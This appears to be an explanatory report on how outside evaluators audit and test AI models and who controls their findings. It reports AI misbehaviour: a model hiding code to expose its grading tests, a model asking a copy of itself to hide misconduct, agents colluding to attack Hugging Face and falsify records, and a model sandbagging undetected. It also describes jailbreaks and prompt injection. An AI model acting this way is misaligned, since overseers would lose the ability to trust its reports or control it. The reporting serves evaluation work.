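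In the second audit, the developer cheats by manipulating answers. When the auditor asks for the model's answer to one input, the developer returns its answer to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction. The researchers measured the probe's success by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

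More data or compute wouldn't help an auditor who sees only the model's predictions. Probes with that access scored about 0.5 however much of either they had, because a plain "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. On average, access to the logit added 0.08 to the score, and the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added another 0.05, possibly because it kept information about the input that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

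For the third audit, which covered lies, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers by language models. In the training examples, the models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply but not those instructions.

Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see, the one closest to the model's output. It added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. More data therefore made up for much of the missing access, but on average not all of it. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and more data could replace the missing layers.

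The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, and the scores for Llama and Mistral dropped to about 0.5. More data often slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes had learned details of the original lies. An auditor who reported 0.99 without testing other kinds of lies would badly mislead people.

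### From small classifiers to frontier models

The first two audits are a poor guide to the numbers for a frontier model. Each classifier took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters, so the largest probes were more than 200 times the size of the models they audited. Goyal and colleagues could also train their probes on over 1,000 similar classifiers whose correct answers they knew, but nobody has that many known examples of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

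The reasons behind the results should apply to frontier models better than the results themselves do. The fairness of a frontier model's decisions still depends on its outputs, and an evaluator can't tell from one plausible answer which input produced it. But a developer determined to cheat could also try to fake the internal data. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than faking an answer, but they didn't test it.

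The lie detection results are more relevant because Llama 70B and Qwen 72B are language models that people use. But they are still far behind the frontier, and detecting lies that a model was told to tell about simple statements is quite different from finding out whether an agent is hiding something during a long task. With only the reply text, scores across the four models ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

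The charts also somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do, because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by its score on the test data. A real auditor wouldn't know which probe was best. But a better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources.

I think the study is good evidence that evaluators should say what question they want to answer when they ask for more access. It is weak evidence that access to one hidden layer would be enough for a frontier model. It also didn't cover helpful-only models or fine-tuning, which are among the most important kinds of access for testing dangerous capabilities. Both let an evaluator change what the model does, while the study's probes only observed it.

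### Theft, leaks and staff time

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who tests the filters may compile a list of ways around them, which criminals could use if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

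Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can study a model's internals through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work in the developer's offices. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each person opened, and the developer can give each evaluator only what their task requires. Evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues compare these arrangements to company mergers, where small "clean teams" read a rival's secret documents but take no part in decisions that might exploit them.

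Some of the proposed technology, such as secure enclaves, isn't ready. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where an evaluator can test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's private material. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

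Evaluators also need to keep their test questions confidential, because a developer could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on this material without permission, but report that companies often won't even promise not to train on it. That is hard to excuse when the same companies expect evaluators to sign strict confidentiality agreements.

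Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than the risk of theft for some developers. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and fix problems, often just before a launch, when staff are busy. A dedicated contact person would help, as would standard terms that the two sides don't have to negotiate each time, but neither would eliminate the work.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly feasible. Their best evidence is that companies have already offered many parts of it. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers detailed information about their filters. Customers can already fine-tune some commercial models, so it would be strange to call fine-tuning too dangerous for a vetted evaluator. AL3 is less clearly feasible, since apparently no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on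 a closed frontier model when they wrote.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

A developer's terms of service can forbid researchers from running a test unless they have a special agreement. To find out whether a model will help write malware, for example, a researcher has to ask it to. The company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish the researcher from a criminal, and the researcher could lose their account halfway through a study. According to Brundage and colleagues, the fear of suspension or legal action discourages people from testing models and from publishing what they find.

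One proposal is to create safe harbours, which are rules that protect people who test in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect a researcher from certain lawsuits, and a technical one would stop the company from closing the researcher's account for legitimate testing. Researchers would need both, because someone protected from lawsuits could still lose access to the model.

To qualify for the protection, researchers would have to follow published rules of engagement, report problems responsibly, and not misuse or take sensitive information. They would still have to obey other laws, and in a dispute they would have to show they had met these conditions. Many companies have a similar arrangement for computer security, with published rules for people who look for flaws in their systems and a place to report what they find.

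One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Checking afterwards whether someone met the conditions only partly solves this, because a harmful answer can't be taken back. A company could reduce the risk by asking researchers to register before they test the most dangerous subjects, but then it would decide who counts as a researcher, and its critics might have trouble registering. For less dangerous subjects, such as bias or bad medical advice, companies have much less reason to require permission first.

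A company might sue a professional auditor if its share price falls after a critical audit, and most auditors have far less money than the developers they examine. Auditors might so avoid the riskiest models, which most need an outside check. But protecting auditors too broadly could leave nobody liable when a model they approved causes harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want narrow legal protection only for auditors who follow good practice.

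Even without new legislation, developers could state on their websites which tests they allow, provide a place to report problems other than security flaws, and promise not to retaliate against people who find them.

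## How do third parties test whether multimodal models are safe?

A model can be unsafe because it has a dangerous ability, because it helps people who ask for something harmful, or because it misbehaves unprompted. Testers need different experiments for each, because a model that refuses every harmful request may still cheat on its owner's tasks.

| Question | How testers approach it | Who does this work |
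|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Switch off as many safeguards as possible and set hard tasks | SecureBio (biology), the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (hacking and other security risks), METR (long tasks without supervision) |
| Will it do so when asked? | Make harmful requests, both plainly and in disguise | SecureBio, the two government bodies, Gray Swan |
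| Does it misbehave unasked? | Set an ordinary task and watch for cheating, deception or broken limits | METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute |

### Can the model do something dangerous?

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known image-based test of a dangerous ability. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, worked with 57 virologists on its 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions cover knowledge that people usually learn in a laboratory rather than from a textbook, and many include a picture the model must interpret. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, so it measures skills that both an ordinary virologist and someone making a weapon would need.

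The current, harder format requires the model to find every correct answer among four to ten statements. Four statements allow 15 combinations and ten allow 1,023, so guessing helps much less than it does on the multiple-choice image tests in the previous sections.

When the test came out in 2025, TIME reported that o3's score of 44% was already about twice the virologists' average in their own specialities. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that the best score on the test's text-only questions had more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

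SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The model scored 52.0% on a test of 322 virology questions, higher than any of the experts who had taken it, and never refused a question. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in a comparable setup, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio gives a margin of error of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, which can only describe how much the score varies when the model repeats the same questions. As an estimate of how the model would do on virology problems in general, the score has a margin of more than five points either way, because the test has only 322 questions.

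Scores with and without images are easy to confuse. Reflection, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also gives a score of 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Reflection used a newer version with 279 questions and ran only the 107 that need no images, leaving out 62% of the test. Reflection warns readers not to treat the result as a score for the full benchmark, and it can't be compared with GPT-5.5's score.

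None of these scores shows that a model would help a beginner make a virus. Reflection tried to measure this more directly in a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. Both models had scored at least 50% on the virology questions without images, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero.

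Reflection's trial can't support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but couldn't measure how much either one helped. The trial was also tiny. If a model gave serious help to one novice in ten, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that a group of ten included nobody it had helped. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, but a safety tester should be most interested in the one novice who made substantial progress.

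Hacking tests can get closer to real hacking, because the model can attack an actual computer network that the testers built. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test from April 2026. One kind used short puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

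The other kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

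But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to the network. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial plant, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial ones.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation, according to The Decoder. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six successes could easily be luck. The industrial result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that simulation before. By November, the institute needed the much harder network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on all twelve attempts.

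### Will it do so when asked?

A model with a dangerous ability is less of a worry if it reliably refuses to use it. SecureBio tests for refusals with BioTIER, a set of 542 written requests. A model should refuse 398 of them, which concern either catastrophic biological harm or legitimate research that someone could exploit. The other 144 are harmless scientific questions, including some on subjects that sound alarming. Testers need the harmless questions because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

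SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release in June 2026. Sol answered 99% of the harmless questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. Reflection ran the same test on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. People can retrain open-weight models to stop refusing, so these models' scores describe only the released versions.

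Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then suggested a "safer" alternative that contained much of the answer. On one protein-design task, it said it was refusing in every run and still earned points. A program that searched for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have counted all of those runs as refusals. Reflection used a panel of three language models to judge whether a response had withheld the information, which is a better method, though the panel can also make mistakes.

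Most of these requests are direct, but a determined person will rephrase them or use a jailbreak. Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5 and sometimes weakened its refusals by making a request sound harmless. They acknowledged that they didn't test jailbreaks systematically.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested a jailbreak when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is too large to blame on the choice of questions alone, although the center was working for a government that wanted the American models to win.

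### Attack success rates and clean results

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. On BioTIER, where the attacks were just direct requests, Sol's rate was 34%.

The number of attempts matters as much here as it does for capability scores, because an attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material the model had to read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success against Sol and a 19% chance against Astra. After 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would rise to 88%.

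For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports the stricter success rate. An automated attacker gets up to *n* attempts, adjusting to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Readers comparing two developers need to check which kind of rate each one used.

Sometimes testers find no failures at all. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

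*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *n*.

| Trials, all without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A 1% failure rate on one type of request could be tolerable if each failure is a mildly rude answer. At that rate, a product that receives a million of those requests a day would fail 10,000 times daily.

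The calculation also underestimates the risk, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what attackers will try. If a tester runs 30 rewordings of each of ten basic requests, the 300 results may contain little more information than ten would. Real attackers also look for a weak spot, share it, and use it repeatedly, rather than picking requests at random. So a clean result on 300 known attacks puts almost no upper limit on how often a new attack could succeed.

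This is one reason the AI Security Institute doesn't treat independent tests as a certificate that a system is safe. It says the science is too young for that, and that its results are a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses.

### Does it misbehave when nobody asks?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to measure its ability, as described in the previous section, and also caught the model cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its final submission.

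Each of the three ways in which METR treated those attempts has a drawback.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model might have managed some of those tasks honestly |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Several of the long tasks then have no data at all |
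| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | The model gets credit for work it didn't do |

METR considers none of the three reliable. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress, and relied little on the time-horizon test.

The test was still quite informative as evidence of misbehaviour, since nobody had asked Sol to cheat. But METR thinks the wording of a task and the prompts in the harness affect how often a model cheats, so the test can't give a fixed rate. A tester could probably get a lower rate by adding a sentence about playing fair.

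METR learned from OpenAI about more serious behaviour. During internal use by OpenAI's staff, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. An outsider with a week of API access would be unlikely to see this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose well before anyone would have tested a finished model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own staff inside AI companies, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

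Apollo Research specialises in the study of scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models "covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals". Cheating on a programming test isn't necessarily scheming, since the cheating may serve no goal beyond a high score. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

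A scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators trying to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave when it isn't. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe they are unobserved.

Test awareness could also make ability tests unreliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without its monitors detecting it. There is no sign that the model does this on its own, but a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety than it was when models couldn't underperform on purpose. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

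### What images, sound and video add

All of the tests so far except the Virology Capabilities Test use text or computer tasks. Multimodal models create further risks, some of which don't appear in text tests.

A harmful request can be split between an image and a sentence. A photograph of a full medicine bottle and the question "Can I take all of these at once?" are each ordinary, but together they may come from someone in danger. In 2025, researchers at Apple built a benchmark called VLSU to test whether models notice such combinations. Models were right more than 90% of the time when the image or the text was clearly unsafe alone, but only 20% to 55% of the time when they had to consider both together. Another 2025 benchmark, Video-SafetyBench, paired videos with questions that looked harmless. The 24 models tested gave unsafe answers about two-thirds of the time on average. Newer models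 may well do better on both benchmarks, but a developer can't show that with text-only tests.

Testers can easily make an audio safety test by having software read out an existing list of written requests, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o in 2024. This shows whether the model still refuses when a request is spoken, but synthetic voices are usually clear and calm, while real users shout, whisper, mumble and talk over a television. Testers would need recordings of real people to find out whether these differences affect the model's refusals.

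Models may also identify people from their faces or voices, which could help a stalker or an employer looking for an anonymous critic. A test of this needs people who have agreed to take part, and both requests the model should answer and requests it should refuse. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o with voices, the released model refused 98% of the time when it should have, and complied 83% of the time when identification was acceptable, for instance with a famous quotation. A face test should also include indirect clues, since a model that refuses to recognise a face might still read the name on a badge.

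When a model produces images or sound, testers have to judge the output too. The main concerns are sexual images of real people or children, and convincing fakes, such as a politician's cloned voice. These tests are unpleasant and sometimes legally risky. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to test a model, so much of the evidence comes from what users have already made.

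### How little published testing covers images

OpenAI lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as examples of the main areas for its independent evaluations. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, uses almost the same categories in a table comparing the dangerous-capability tests that eight developers had published by late 2025. The only tests in the table that clearly use images are the virology questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran in some form, and a test of whether OpenAI's model would be honest about a missing image. xAI ran the virology test without its images. The table lists no biological tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

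The outside testers' own reports also describe little testing with images. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 covers seven sets of tests, one of which, the Virology Capabilities Test, includes images. METR tested Sol on software tasks, and the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's ability to break into computers. OpenAI's own card for GPT-6 Astra has less than a page on image input, though image generators often have separate cards.

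These priorities are defensible because a bioweapon could kill far more people than a bad answer about a photograph, and outside testers often have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra and cut back its assessment. But the most widespread and best-documented harm from a multimodal model so far came from an image editor.

### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, xAI's social network, X, let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. People immediately started asking Grok to undress women in photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

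The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had made in 11 days. It classified about 65% of the sample as sexualised and from this estimated a total of 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* separately estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images from nine days in the same period, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

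The sampling error for the larger figure is small, less than one percentage point with a random sample of 20,000. The estimate for children is less precise because 23,000 out of 4.6 million means only about 100 images in the sample, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could easily cause a larger error than sampling.

The gap between 65% and 41% comes mostly from what each group counted. The campaign group included men and children, and the two groups may also have used different standards for clothing and poses. Neither figure shows how many people's photographs Grok altered without consent. The campaign group didn't look at the prompts, so its total includes pictures of imaginary people and may include some that users made of themselves. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million images showed a real person who hadn't agreed, that would be 300,000 images in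 less than two weeks.

xAI responded in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but didn't make the model any safer. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too. Elon Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000, since a sexualised image needn't be a naked one.

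Reuters then tested the new restrictions. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The 14-point fall could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 17 points. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests. xAI sent its standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

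Because the success rate was 82%, three independent requests would have exposed this problem more than 99% of the time. Testers could have found it before release without helpful-only models, access to the weights or 20 business days.

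## Who pays for the evaluation, and who decides what is published?

A developer can influence what the public learns from an outside evaluation without changing the results. It usually chooses the evaluator, negotiates the questions and dates, and has some say over the report, and it sometimes pays the evaluator. These arrangements were publicly disputed in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as embedded evaluators.

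### How a developer can shape an evaluation

Brundage and colleagues explain that developers mostly negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can look for another with easier ones, and it may not tell the public which one it picked. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them, so readers can't check the assessors' expertise or their connections to the company.

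The developer also influences what evaluators test. An evaluator who agrees to test whether a model can write malware may do it perfectly and still never learn that staff ignored a warning about the same model. A critical report also has less effect if it comes out after customers depend on the product.

A developer with the right to approve reports can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and five evaluators each have an independent 70% chance of finding it. If all five publish, the chance that at least one reports the flaw is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. But the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and in that case the developer could block the reports that mention the flaw and publish the rest.

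Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Evaluators may also censor themselves because they need the developer's permission to test the next model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

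### Who could pay?

Evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may start to rubber-stamp them, perhaps without realising it. They suggest other sources, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. Some governments already fund their own evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year.

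| Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It has the money and can start quickly | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Philanthropy | A harsh report doesn't cost the evaluator a customer | Donors may lose interest or have their own stake in AI |
| Government | It can give evaluators a steady budget | Priorities can change after an election |
| A pooled fund or industry levy | No single developer controls the evaluator's income | Companies may influence whoever runs the fund |
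| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care most about losses their policies cover |
| Business customers | They want to know whether the product is safe to use | They may not pay to test for harm to other people |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one payment model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. A 0.1% levy on revenue would raise $1 million for every $1 billion, which is about the lowest cost they estimate for one audit at their second assurance level.

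Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said publicly that the work was urgent and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". A few weeks later, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators were supposed to be independent of the developer, for instance by owning none of its shares and taking none of its funding. Faculty wouldn't meet that condition, though the condition may be sensible for evaluators with more access.

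METR doesn't accept payment from developers for these assessments. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. This funding should make it easier for METR to say no to a developer. But METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse to give it access again.

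A pooled fund would have the same weakness if developers still picked their evaluators. The fund would protect evaluators better if it also assigned them, as long as developers didn't control the assignments.

### The AEF-1 standard

Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for lenient evaluators. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and have proposed a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues summarise its disclosure requirements under four headings:

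- who the evaluator is;
- what the evaluation covers;
- what limits the developer put on access;
- what limits it put on publication.

They also cite AEF-1 on evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. An evaluator should decide what to measure, how to bring out a model's abilities, and what counts as success or failure. Otherwise a developer could hire an outsider merely to repeat its own tests.

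The four disclosures are useful, but they don't stop an evaluator from accepting a severe restriction on publishing, as long as it describes the restriction honestly. Readers would at least know how much to trust the report. The standard is also voluntary, and evaluators who insist on it may lose work to those who don't.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good example of how much an investigation's terms matter, because the investigators described theirs in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined as a contractor (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

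OpenAI and the investigators planned two days on site, at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and they returned for another two days to study a fuller set of transcripts.

The extra time let the investigators correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually meant the agent that had organised much of the cheating.

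The seven agreed questions were about the agents' behaviour, including the order of events, how the agents worked together, why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their task, and how they tried to tamper with their own records. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their tests worked so they could fool it.

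OpenAI excluded several other subjects from the review, including earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own systems, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. It set the start of the review period at 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) omits the earlier days, giving the period as 7 to 13 July.

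The public therefore got an outside account of the agents' behavior but had to rely on OpenAI to describe its own actions. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to check its key findings. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and couldn't verify it, although OpenAI had used their work in writing it.

The model most responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the investigators couldn't query it. They could read what it had done in July but couldn't test whether it would do the same thing under different instructions.

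The investigators also had far too much to read, with roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or about 70 per person for each of the six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, as the investigators found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

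### What OpenAI removed and what METR changed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. That right is very broad, because almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public.

OpenAI seems to have used its power to remove material fairly sparingly. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' written reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also had to leave out some figures and part of one agent's name. They state on the front page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so in the text.

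OpenAI also commented on the draft, and Wijk and colleagues responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't judge how much these edits mattered without seeing the earlier draft. An edit could move a troubling finding from the first page to the twentieth, where fewer people would notice it, without changing any facts. There is no evidence that this happened, and the published version opens with some very embarrassing findings.

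The investigators disclose that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI for experiments. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire basic audit. Because METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, they create less financial dependence than a fee would, but the investigation still relied on a large contribution from OpenAI.

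The investigators explain in a footnote that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their main claims and praise OpenAI for sharing so much during a live investigation.

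The investigators' worry about whether OpenAI or Anthropic would call them next time is reasonable, and it is also the strongest evidence that the arrangement wasn't fully independent. They could refuse OpenAI's money and still have this worry. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wants companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get, or lawmakers to force them to do so after serious incidents.

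### The dispute over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

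Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator later that month, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month: control over their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

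Reuters reported on 13 October that the private negotiations had been quite different from the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

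Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

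OpenAI also dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI rejected that account and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, as CNBC reported in October.

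The two explanations could both be true, since a company's rules on sensitive information might forbid the conversations an evaluator needs. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the information the employees shared was dangerous or merely inconvenient. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

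### What the companies had agreed by December

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the agreement gave six METR employees Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. It excluded customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

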